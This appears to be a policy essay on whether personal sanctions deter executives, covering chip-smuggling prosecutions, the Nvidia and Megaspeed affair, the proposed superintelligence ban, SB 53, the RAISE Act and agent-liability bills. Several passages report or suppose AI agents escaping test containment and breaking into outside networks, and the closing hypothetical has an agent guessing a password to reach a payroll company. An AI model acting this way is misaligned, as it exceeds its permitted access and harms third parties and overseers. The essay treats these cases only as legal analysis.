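John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested deterrence in 1991 by interviewing the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes. They asked each how likely inspectors were to catch a breach, how likely punishment was to follow, and how severe it would be. They then compared the answers with how well each home had met 31 official standards of care. Homes whose heads expected severe penalties did not meet the standards better. Only the perceived chance that the state would detect a breach showed any sign of a link to compliance.

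The penalties discussed in the interviews fell largely on the home, such as the loss of government funding, so the study was only partly a test of personal sanctions. The interviews also can't show what caused what, because a bad inspection may persuade a manager that inspectors catch everything.

In a later study, Makkai and Braithwaite followed nursing homes from one inspection to the next. Compliance improved where inspectors expressed clear disapproval but treated the managers as people who could do better. It got worse where inspectors were lenient and where they humiliated people. This is some evidence against published self-criticism meant mainly to shame, and in favour of a frank hearing that ends with a promise to fix something.

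*What Works?* (2016), a review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, pooled 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime in general. Single measures, such as a new law or a punitive sanction, had mixed effects. Combinations of measures reduced offending by both companies and individuals, and the reviewers thought regular inspections with some education for the industry were especially promising. These findings are limited because few of the studies were experiments and they covered offences ranging from pollution to fraud.

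Two American studies support the emphasis on detection. In California, David Levine and colleagues compared 409 workplaces chosen at random for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent after an inspection, and their cost fell by 26 per cent. Matthew Johnson studied press releases that the federal safety regulator issued when a company's fine was above a cut-off. He estimated in 2020 that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. The releases named companies, not their leaders, but publicity can deter people who have not been caught themselves.

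Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang's study of politically connected Chinese firms suggests that the risk of removal is not enough to make executives prevent accidents without inspections. Well-connected executives tended to leave after fatal accidents, but connected firms remained more dangerous than unconnected ones. In years without deaths, inspectors reported fewer major safety violations at connected firms. After a death, they reported violations at the same rate at both kinds of firm. Connections seem to have protected firms from routine checks, and the risk of removal did not make up for that. Connected and unconnected firms may differ in other ways, but the pattern also appeared when Fisman and Wang compared the same firm over time.

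### Certainty and severity

| Setting | Sanction | Design | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2017–23 (Park and colleagues) | Prison or fines for leaders, fines for companies | Covered against uncovered firms, before and after | No significant fall in injuries or deaths | Two years, with few convictions |
| New England banks, 1867–80 (Koudijs and colleagues) | Loss of household wealth | Bankers who married before and after a legal change | Less risk where bankers had more to lose | No accidents, and no finding of fault |
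| US banks in the Great Depression (Aldunate and colleagues) | Extra liability for shareholders | Neighbouring states with different rules | Distress 29% higher under limited liability | Most shareholders were not leaders |
| US listed companies (Chan and colleagues) | Clawback of pay | Before and after voluntary adoption | Fewer corrected accounts, but manipulation took other forms | Companies chose to adopt |
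| Australian nursing homes (Braithwaite and Makkai) | Mostly penalties on the home | Interviews compared with inspection results | Severity had no effect; detection had a slight one | Cause and effect unclear |
| Corporate crime (Schell-Busey and colleagues) | Many kinds | Review of 58 studies | Single measures mixed, combinations better | Few experiments |
| Chinese listed firms (Fisman and Wang) | Executives leave after deaths | Connected against unconnected firms | Two to three times the death rate where firms were connected | Firms may differ in other ways |
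| California workplaces (Levine and colleagues) | Inspection, with company fines | Random selection | Injuries down 9.4% | No personal sanction |
| US workplaces (Johnson) | Bad publicity for a company | Fines just above and below a cut-off | One press release worth 210 inspections | Company named, not its leaders |

The studies suggest that the likelihood of a penalty matters more than its severity. Korea greatly raised the maximum penalty for a chief executive but left the chance of prison low, and there is little evidence so far that this has reduced accidents. The most reliable of the nine studies found that inspections with modest company fines reduced injuries in California.

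Severity still matters when the penalty is close to automatic. The New England bankers could expect to lose a great deal of money if the bank failed. The closest equivalent today is probably deferred pay that a company cancels after any serious incident. Prison is the least similar, because a prosecutor must first prove a breach, causation and usually some fault. If a legislature had a fixed budget for making AI executives more careful, these results would support spending most of it on inspectors and requiring companies to defer a large part of executives' pay.

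### Rare catastrophes

All this evidence concerns events that happen fairly often, and it would be much harder to learn whether a sanction prevents a rare disaster. Suppose an industry has a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a new law halves that chance. The probability of 20 years without a catastrophe would rise from 67 to 82 per cent, so getting through those years without one would be very weak evidence that the law had worked. Researchers would have to count near misses instead, which companies can hide far more easily than deaths.

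Everyday accidents and disasters can also have different causes. In the first half of 2026, deaths from falls in Korea dropped by a third, but deaths at manufacturing workplaces with 50 or more workers rose from 28 to 57. Two disasters, a fire at a car parts factory and an explosion at Hanwha Aerospace, killed 19 people. Two events can't establish a trend, but there is an earlier example of the same mismatch. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery had taken a low rate of minor injuries as a sign of safety before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

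Most workplace deaths in Korea also involve hazards that everyone understands. Falls caused 41 per cent of them in 2025, and the precautions against falls are railings and harnesses. If the threat of prison has done little to prevent these deaths, it seems unlikely to do more to prevent accidents with AI agents, where a well-meaning executive may not know which precautions would work. However, sanctions may work better on decisions that leaders make themselves. The heads of large AI companies personally approve some of the riskiest decisions, whereas the head of a building firm rarely decides who wears a harness.

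The banking studies are probably the best guide to catastrophes, because depressions are rare and bankers had to prepare for them years ahead. They suggest that people take less of this kind of risk when their own wealth is at stake. But a banker in 1870 could remember earlier panics, whereas an AI executive may think a catastrophe is impossible and so not expect to be punished for one. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to try him. A sanction that depends on a catastrophe happening is therefore a weak deterrent for the worst cases. Legislators would do better to attach sanctions to things that happen every month, such as restarting a test after an agent has escaped, and to have inspectors check a random sample of them.

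## Rules on chips and training runs

Governments can limit who builds powerful AI by controlling sales of advanced chips, rentals of computing power on those chips, or large training runs, in which a developer uses thousands of chips for months to produce a model. The United States restricts chip sales to China and, since November 2026, has also restricted some rentals. No federal law limits training runs, but a bill in Congress would ban some of them and imprison offenders for up to 20 years.

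People who break chip rules usually do so on purpose. A trader who smuggles banned chips into China has to lie about their destination in documents for customs officers, banks and shipping companies, so a prosecutor can often show what one person did and knew. After an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, a prosecutor would have to work out which of many people should have foreseen it.

The case against Greg Lui, who owns a small Californian company called Earthmade Computer, includes this kind of evidence. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). In evidence that no jury has heard yet, prosecutors cite a $7.6 million order for 27 servers containing Nvidia's H100 chip, and a packing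 list that gives their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, they allege, an associate of Lui's told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese developer can rent time on them in another country. The Commerce Department, which runs US export controls, issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to export covered chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies from China and other restricted places, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. That limit equals roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Proving what a supplier knew about a data centre's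 customers is harder than counting chips.

### Penalties and fault in export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides four main penalties for individuals.

| Penalty | Maximum | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | 20 years per violation | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Criminal fine | $1 million per violation | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt |
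| Civil penalty | $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is more | A violation, usually without proof of fault |
| Loss of export privileges | Up to 10 years after a conviction | A conviction; Commerce can also impose a ban for a violation it proves itself |

Courts generally take "wilfully" to mean that the defendant knew her conduct was illegal, even if she didn't know which regulation she was breaking. That knowledge is harder to prove than the reckless disregard for mine safety rules that was enough to convict Don Blankenship.

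US courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so an executive can't protect herself simply by refusing to look. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is very probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who never suspected anything is not wilfully blind, however careless she was.

The civil penalty has a much lower standard of fault, and it grows with the size of the deal. On $300 million of servers it could reach $600 million, which would ruin almost any trader. For large manufacturers, though, Commerce usually penalises the company, so a chipmaker's chief executive has little reason to fear a civil penalty herself. Losing her export privileges would probably hurt her more, because she could then take no part in exports that the rules cover, and a chipmaker that sells worldwide could hardly employ her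 as chief executive.

### Owners, brokers and a co-founder

In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

The Justice Department announced one of its chip investigations, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company had already pleaded guilty over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors also charged the owner of a New York technology company and the head of a Beijing firm's American subsidiary. The same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026). Hsu had therefore admitted to smuggling a chip that approved Chinese customers would soon be able to buy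 legally. He still broke the law as it stood, but his conduct looks less blameworthy once the government has decided to allow the chip's sale.

The most senior person charged seems to be a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a large server maker. In March 2026 the authorities accused him of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, and he pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

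Actual sentences may be far below the maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally. One case is not enough to predict other sentences, and judges may be harsher when more chips are involved.

Apart from the Super Micro co-founder, the defendants whose positions are known mostly ran small businesses, like the people Korean courts have convicted over workplace deaths. Smugglers may prefer small companies because they are easy to set up and abandon. But the supply chain also protects senior people at manufacturers, because the person who lies about where the chips are going may be several sales away from them. Nvidia's chips, for example, go to server makers, then to distributors and data centres.

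Prosecutors have sometimes penalised a large company but not its executives. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The Justice Department announced no charges against Cadence executives at the time.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, runs data centres from Singapore. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether the company was diverting chips to China. Investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June they inspected Megaspeed together with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

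*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts Jensen Huang's resignation and return as Nvidia's chief executive. On 29 October 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang (no relation) was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to him. On 8 November he admitted to an affair with her, and the board opened an independent investigation. He resigned on 12 November, after a report of a second affair, while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value over the next few days. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but it had reinstated him by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors.

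Jensen Huang left over his private relationships and the security risk they might have created. No court or regulator had found that he or Nvidia had broken export law, and by early December prosecutors had announced no charges against him or Megaspeed.

The spying claim is also unproven. CNN reported that US officials disagreed about the evidence, and the attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk. China calls the claim groundless. Singapore's police lacked enough evidence that Alice Huang had lied about server purchases, but they concluded that she had deliberately given false information to play down her role at Megaspeed and gave her a stern warning, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*.

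On the day Huang got his job back, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them American technology, and officials will normally refuse one. A committee from several departments decides on additions to the list by majority vote, according to the Federal Register (2024). Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert chips. That doesn't establish that any of them has smuggled anything. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary is on the list, called its inclusion "erroneous" and promised a legal challenge, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

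### What Huang told Congress

Jensen Huang answered questions from House members in private on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. He told the senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied. But he said Nvidia had obeyed export law, had not knowingly diverted chips and had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). He also said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after it blocked some of Nvidia's checks.

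Huang said he learnt of that decision only later and could not recall when. House members who questioned Teter said he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told Huang she didn't know whether his ignorance was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". If someone proved willful blindness, meaning that he had suspected smuggling and avoided finding out, he could be guilty of a crime. Incompetence would be negligence at most, which export law does not punish with prison.

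Under a British-style duty to take reasonable steps, a regulator could ask why nobody had told the chief executive that the company had cut off a major customer over a possible breach or, if someone had told him, what he did about it. The regulator could ask this whether or not Alice Huang was a spy.

The government had allowed some of the sales that angered senators. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. An executive who sells under a valid licence does not break the rule, even if the licence was a mistake. Members of Congress want to use the annual defence bill to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such a ban would make fault easier to prove, because an executive could no longer argue about what a licence covered.

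### Can a removal last?

Huang was out for 11 days, and Sam Altman was out of OpenAI for less than a week in 2023. If a company's value depends heavily on one person, its directors have a strong reason to take him back. If Nvidia's directors thought that replacing Huang would permanently cost shareholders even a tenth of the $1 trillion fall, they would have to justify a $100 billion loss to punish him. An executive who expects his board to think this way has little reason to fear dismissal.

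The fall in the share price probably overstates how much investors value Huang, because they were also learning about the scandal and the prospect of tighter export controls. It is also unclear how much the price influenced the board, which was still refusing to reinstate him on 17 November. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Vance told Huang the administration would assure directors that his return posed no security risk, so political pressure may have mattered more than the share price.

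Huang owns roughly 3.5 per cent of Nvidia, so the fall cost him about $35 billion on paper, at least temporarily. No fine for an individual in export law comes close to that. But share prices respond to whatever investors dislike, and Nvidia's might well have risen if he had smuggled chips successfully.

A court-ordered ban would last longer than a dismissal because the company's board could not reverse it. But a court could impose one only if a breach were proven. A president who lobbies a company's directors can also put pressure on the prosecutors he appoints, or pardon an executive after a federal conviction.

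A sanction narrower than dismissing Huang might last longer. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia was appointing a new chief compliance officer and had set up a board committee on export controls. If the compliance officer could block a sale and only the committee could overrule her, Huang could keep running the company without deciding who gets its chips. Shareholders would have much less reason to resist this than his dismissal. The arrangement would work only if the directors were willing to side with her against him.

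### Twenty years for building superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also want personal penalties for training AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Anyone who tries to violate or get around these prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning it would have to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

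"Any person" could include a junior engineer as well as the chief executive. The summary gives no fault standard, so courts would probably require a guilty mind. The crime of attempt also normally requires intent to commit the forbidden act, so a developer could argue that she meant only to build a better model, not a superintelligent one. If a court accepted this, the ban would not cover the people most likely to build superintelligence, who might not know how capable a model would be until they had trained it.

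The definition makes this worse. The summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. That might include some models already in use. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, in the Orlando Advocate, reports that the sponsors introduced the bill with a different description, a system that exceeds human abilities across "most domains". Under either wording, a prosecutor could list tasks at which a model beats people, the defence could list tasks at which it fails, and a jury would have to decide which list mattered more.

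Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, a capability nobody can safely test by having a model attempt it. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but investigators have no measurement for superintelligence comparable to weighing plutonium.

Supporters could reply that executives will keep well away from a vague limit but may stop just short of a precise one. This is a reasonable argument for a regulator's power to halt a project but a poor one for prison, because the US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid.

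Other parts of the proposal describe conduct that a court could identify much more easily.

| Conduct | What a court would need to decide |
|---|---|
| Building a superintelligent system | Whether the system meets a disputed definition, and what the developer expected |
| Training advanced AI during the pause | Whether the run was large enough to count, if the law sets a size |
| Deploying a system without federal approval | Whether the agency had approved it |
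| Keeping a system after an order to destroy it | Whether the developer received the order and obeyed it |

A developer who ignored an order could hardly claim not to have known what the law required, so long sentences would be easier to defend for the last two offences than for the first. The bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and it was still a proposal in December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump could veto the bill.

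### Registering large training runs

A duty to register large training runs would be easier to enforce. Lawmakers already measure runs by the number of operations they use. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations, or after it becomes known that the model will.

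An inspector can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice a developer might get 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the run would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 145 days. By then it would have used nearly 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

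A senior executive has to approve spending on a large training run, so prosecutors would probably find a budget with that executive's name on it. They could then prove that the executive knew how large the run was without proving that he or she knew it was dangerous. Electricity bills and chip logs would help show whether the company had reported the run's size honestly.

The number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, though. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a threshold set today may miss dangerous models in a few years. Companies could also stop just below the threshold, or split one run into several smaller ones. A regulator could prevent splitting by counting all the computation that goes into a model, including later rounds of training.

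Registration would not stop accidents either. Even if OpenAI had registered every training run before July 2026, its agents could still have broken into Hugging Face, because the failure happened during testing. Registration would mainly help inspectors know which companies to visit. One Senate bill goes further and would require developers of covered systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme, according to congress.wiki. Checking whether a company has joined would be about as easy as checking whether it has registered a run.

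Twenty years in prison would be far too much for failing to register a training run, since an unregistered run may harm nobody. A personal fine, or a short ban from approving further runs, seems about right for an executive who knew the run was over the threshold and didn't register it. Prison could be reserved for those who falsify the figures, which is close to what prosecutors accuse chip smugglers of doing with shipping papers.

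## Rules on releasing and operating AI systems

Laws on releasing and operating AI systems come closer to covering failures like the break-in at Hugging Face than a registration rule does. The laws passed so far almost entirely penalise companies rather than the people who run them. Several bills in Congress would go further, and Florida is already suing a chief executive under consumer protection law.

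### What the existing laws punish

California's SB 53 places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines these as developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and imposes many of the same duties. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Senate's online edition of the state code.

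| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Can it penalise an individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Not expressly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a statement of ownership | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Possibly, over the ownership statement |
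| EU AI Act (riskiest general-purpose models) | Assess and reduce the gravest risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | Only if the individual is the provider |

Illinois's SB 315 shares California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it also excludes most near misses, a gap that Arnold and Llerena found in the California law.

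The penalty section of SB 53, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), allows fines against a company that breaks its own safety framework, so a company whose framework promises little is unlikely to be fined for breaking it. Only the state's attorney general can sue. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill originally allowed fines of up to $10 million, and legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

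A company with $20 billion in annual sales could owe up to $600 million under the European rules, 600 times the Californian maximum for one violation. The European Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

An attorney general might argue that SB 53 applies to a founder personally. The law defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and a founder who orders a training run has arguably initiated it. She could also meet the revenue test, because it counts the revenue of any company she controls. Courts would probably reject this argument, since duties such as publishing a framework on the developer's "internet website" only make sense for a company.

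New York's law leaves slightly more room for personal liability. Its definition of "person" includes individuals, and it separately penalises "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current ownership statement or submits false information in one. An executive who falsified the statement might therefore be personally liable, though this requirement has little to do with preventing accidents.

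The statement must also name three people whom officials can contact. Their only duty under the law is to receive inquiries, so after an incident New York officials could not tell from the statement who should have prevented it. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by also requiring the name of the executive responsible for following the safety framework.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

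Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, to people and companies whose AI agents break into computers. It has separate tests for operators, who run an agent, and developers, who build it.

Under Hawley's proposal, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss", in MeriTalk's summary. Recklessness is normally a person's state of mind, so it is unclear whether the word refers to the agent or the operator. If it refers to the agent, a prosecutor would have to show only that the operator knew it was running one, which comes close to strict liability. If it refers to the operator, the prosecutor would have to show that the operator knew the agent might hack something. Hawley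 seems to mean the operator, because he wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Hawley's own account mentions only companies that know what their agents can do. A developer that never tested its agent for hacking could therefore escape liability under Hawley's version, but not under the "reason to know" version if a competent developer would have run the test.

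Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time", but neither test, as reported, mentions the head of a company. A company can't go to prison, so to imprison its chief executive, a prosecutor would have to show that she was personally an operator or developer, or that she was an accomplice, which generally requires intent to help commit the crime.

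The existing hacking law applies to individuals, so someone could go to prison under an extended version of it. But the most obvious operator of an agent is the person who started it, who is more likely to be an engineer or a customer's employee than a chief executive. Murphy's claim is therefore stronger than the reported tests support. The sponsors could make the claim true by covering any officer who had the authority to stop the agent and failed to use it, much as the Supreme Court did for food executives in the Park case.

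The operator test could also apply to many small businesses. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose commercial terms make customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can't stop a prosecutor from charging the provider, but it may leave the customer to pay for the damage. If a dental practice uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices and the agent breaks into an insurer's system, a prosecutor can easily show who started the agent. Proving what the provider's executives had reason to know about it would take much longer. Most of the company heads convicted by South Korean courts over workplace deaths ran small firms, and AI cases could follow the same pattern.

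The bill's civil provisions may be its most useful part against large companies. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask a court to block an operator or developer that commits or attempts a hacking offence. Such an order would take effect much sooner than a prison sentence, and an executive who defied it could hardly claim ignorance.

### Federal orders, employees and a liability shield

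The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December.

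Anthropic published an outline for a federal law in July 2025. The law would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, forbidden them to lie about following those frameworks, and relied on civil penalties, much as SB 53 does now.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. These penalties might fall on the wrong people. Developers sometimes switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, as OpenAI did in July. Unless the bill exempted approved tests, an engineer could face charges for following instructions while the executive who approved the test did not. A better rule would punish whoever had the authority to approve the change and ignored the conditions for doing it safely.

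By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms". A Democratic state senator introduced the bill in February. It defines critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model causes or materially enables. The model must either help create or use a weapon of mass destruction, or act without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

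The developer would have to meet three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a report on the model's safety when it released the model.

The second and third conditions don't apply if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee that the new model will differ materially in abilities or risks from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can also satisfy them by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

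The bill gives developers a reason to publish their safety plans and let outsiders test their models. Its supporters can argue that one negligent mistake shouldn't destroy a company that took its published duties seriously. But the bill's protection from liability applies only to the worst disasters, so a developer might owe nothing if its negligence killed 100 people, even though it could be sued under ordinary law if its negligence killed ten. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a developer would owe full damages for the 100 deaths however careful it had been.

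SB 3444 might make executives easier to sue than their companies. Its liability shield protects a "developer", meaning a person or organisation that has trained a model or initiated its training, and the bill doesn't mention officers or employees. An executive who negligently approves a release can often be sued for her own negligence. If a court decided that she was not a developer herself, the shield would cover her company but not her. The sponsor probably doesn't want that result, and could clarify in the bill whether executives share the protection.

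### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. According to Dickinson Wright, he alleges that they engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, which include overstating how safe a product is. Unlike a claim under hacking law, this doesn't require the state to prove that anyone meant an agent to break into anything. The state can concentrate on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time.

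Florida wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. It also wants OpenAI to stop promoting ChatGPT as safe or accurate, making it seem human, and letting Florida's minors use it. In early November, Florida was still asking for a temporary injunction.

If the court ordered OpenAI to do these things, its officers would have to obey whether or not the suit named them. Naming Altman matters more if he leaves, because an order against him could still apply at another company. Being named also exposes him to penalties. Florida's consumer protection statute allows fines of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the person "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is in effect a negligence standard. If a court counted 10,000 misled customers as separate violations, the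 maximum fine would be $100 million.

Altman could reply that he did not personally write or approve the advertising. Florida courts generally hold an individual liable only if he took part in the deception or had the authority to control it. Altman speaks so often about his company's products that he is more exposed than most chief executives to a finding that he took part. His defence to the claim about developing new models is stronger, because a court may doubt that consumer protection law, which concerns how companies treat their customers, allows it to supervise research on a model the company has not sold.

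OpenAI has given a different defence in a second suit, which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brought under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. The company points to its published technical report, its decision to slow development and a model it held back for failing its safety standards. These are good reasons for a court to order less drastic changes, but all three came after the breach, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI was careful before July.

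### Executives in European courts

European prosecutors have gone further than Florida against technology executives, mostly over what users posted on their platforms. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. Investigating judges placed him under formal investigation for complicity in crimes committed through the service and for refusing to give information to the authorities. He had to post €5 million in bail and stay in France. The judges lifted his travel restrictions in November 2025, when he had still not gone to trial.

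The European case closest to those in the United States involves Elon Musk. In February 2026 French prosecutors searched the Paris office of his social network, X, and summoned him and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews. Their inquiry covers sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial produced by Grok, the chatbot built into X. No user is wholly to blame for what a chatbot writes, so prosecutors may have to decide what an executive should have done about a model's behaviour. But Grok and the complaints about it were public, whereas outsiders rarely know about warnings from an internal test.

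An older Italian case shows that such prosecutions can fail. In 2010 a Milan court gave three Google executives suspended sentences over a user-uploaded video of teenagers bullying a disabled boy. The executives had not made the video or handled it themselves, and an appeal court acquitted them in 2012.

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. If the company doesn't comply and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this, she can go to prison for up to two years. It is much easier to judge whether she met this duty than whether she should have predicted what a model would do. A similar rule would suit AI companies well because it would help investigators find out what happened during a test.

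### A break-in during a test

Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased agent in a closed network. In March the agent finds a way onto the internet. The engineer on duty closes the gap and records it in a log that goes to the head of research. In April the agent finds another gap during a new test, guesses a password and enters the network of a payroll company, which spends $400,000 on repairs. Nobody is hurt. The chief executive approved the testing programme, but nobody told him about the March incident.

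A prosecutor would first need to identify who had a duty to contain the agent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't assign that duty to any individual. They require the company to describe how it manages risks from the internal use of its models, and to follow that description. The head of research probably had the most control over the test, but she would be legally responsible for it only if another rule gave her the duty.

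The test would not count as deployment in California or New York. Both states' laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation. The company wouldn't have to publish a release report, but it would still have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The EU AI Act is less clear. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but lawyers could dispute whether the exemption covers a new model from a company that already sells an earlier version. Slabe's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would settle this question by treating internal use as deployment.

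The table applies the laws and proposals to the company's leaders.

| Law or proposal | Would it cover the test? | Where the case against a leader fails |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, as internal use | Any penalty falls on the company, and a loss of $400,000 is far below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm |
| Current hacking law | Only if someone meant the agent to break in | Nobody did |
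| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably, since the company both built and ran the agent | She may not be a "developer" or "operator", and her safeguards may have been reasonable |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if the commerce secretary had restricted internal use | There was no such order to disobey |
| Khanna's planned bill | Only if someone disabled a safeguard or the system was unauthorised | The agent found the gap itself |
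| SB 3444 | No | The harm is too small for the shield to apply, so ordinary negligence law decides |

The failure under current hacking law matters most because that law already carries prison sentences. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes the Justice Department's rule that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. When the agent entered the payroll company's network, neither the head of research nor the chief executive knew it was there. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to this law, as it stands, for such cases.

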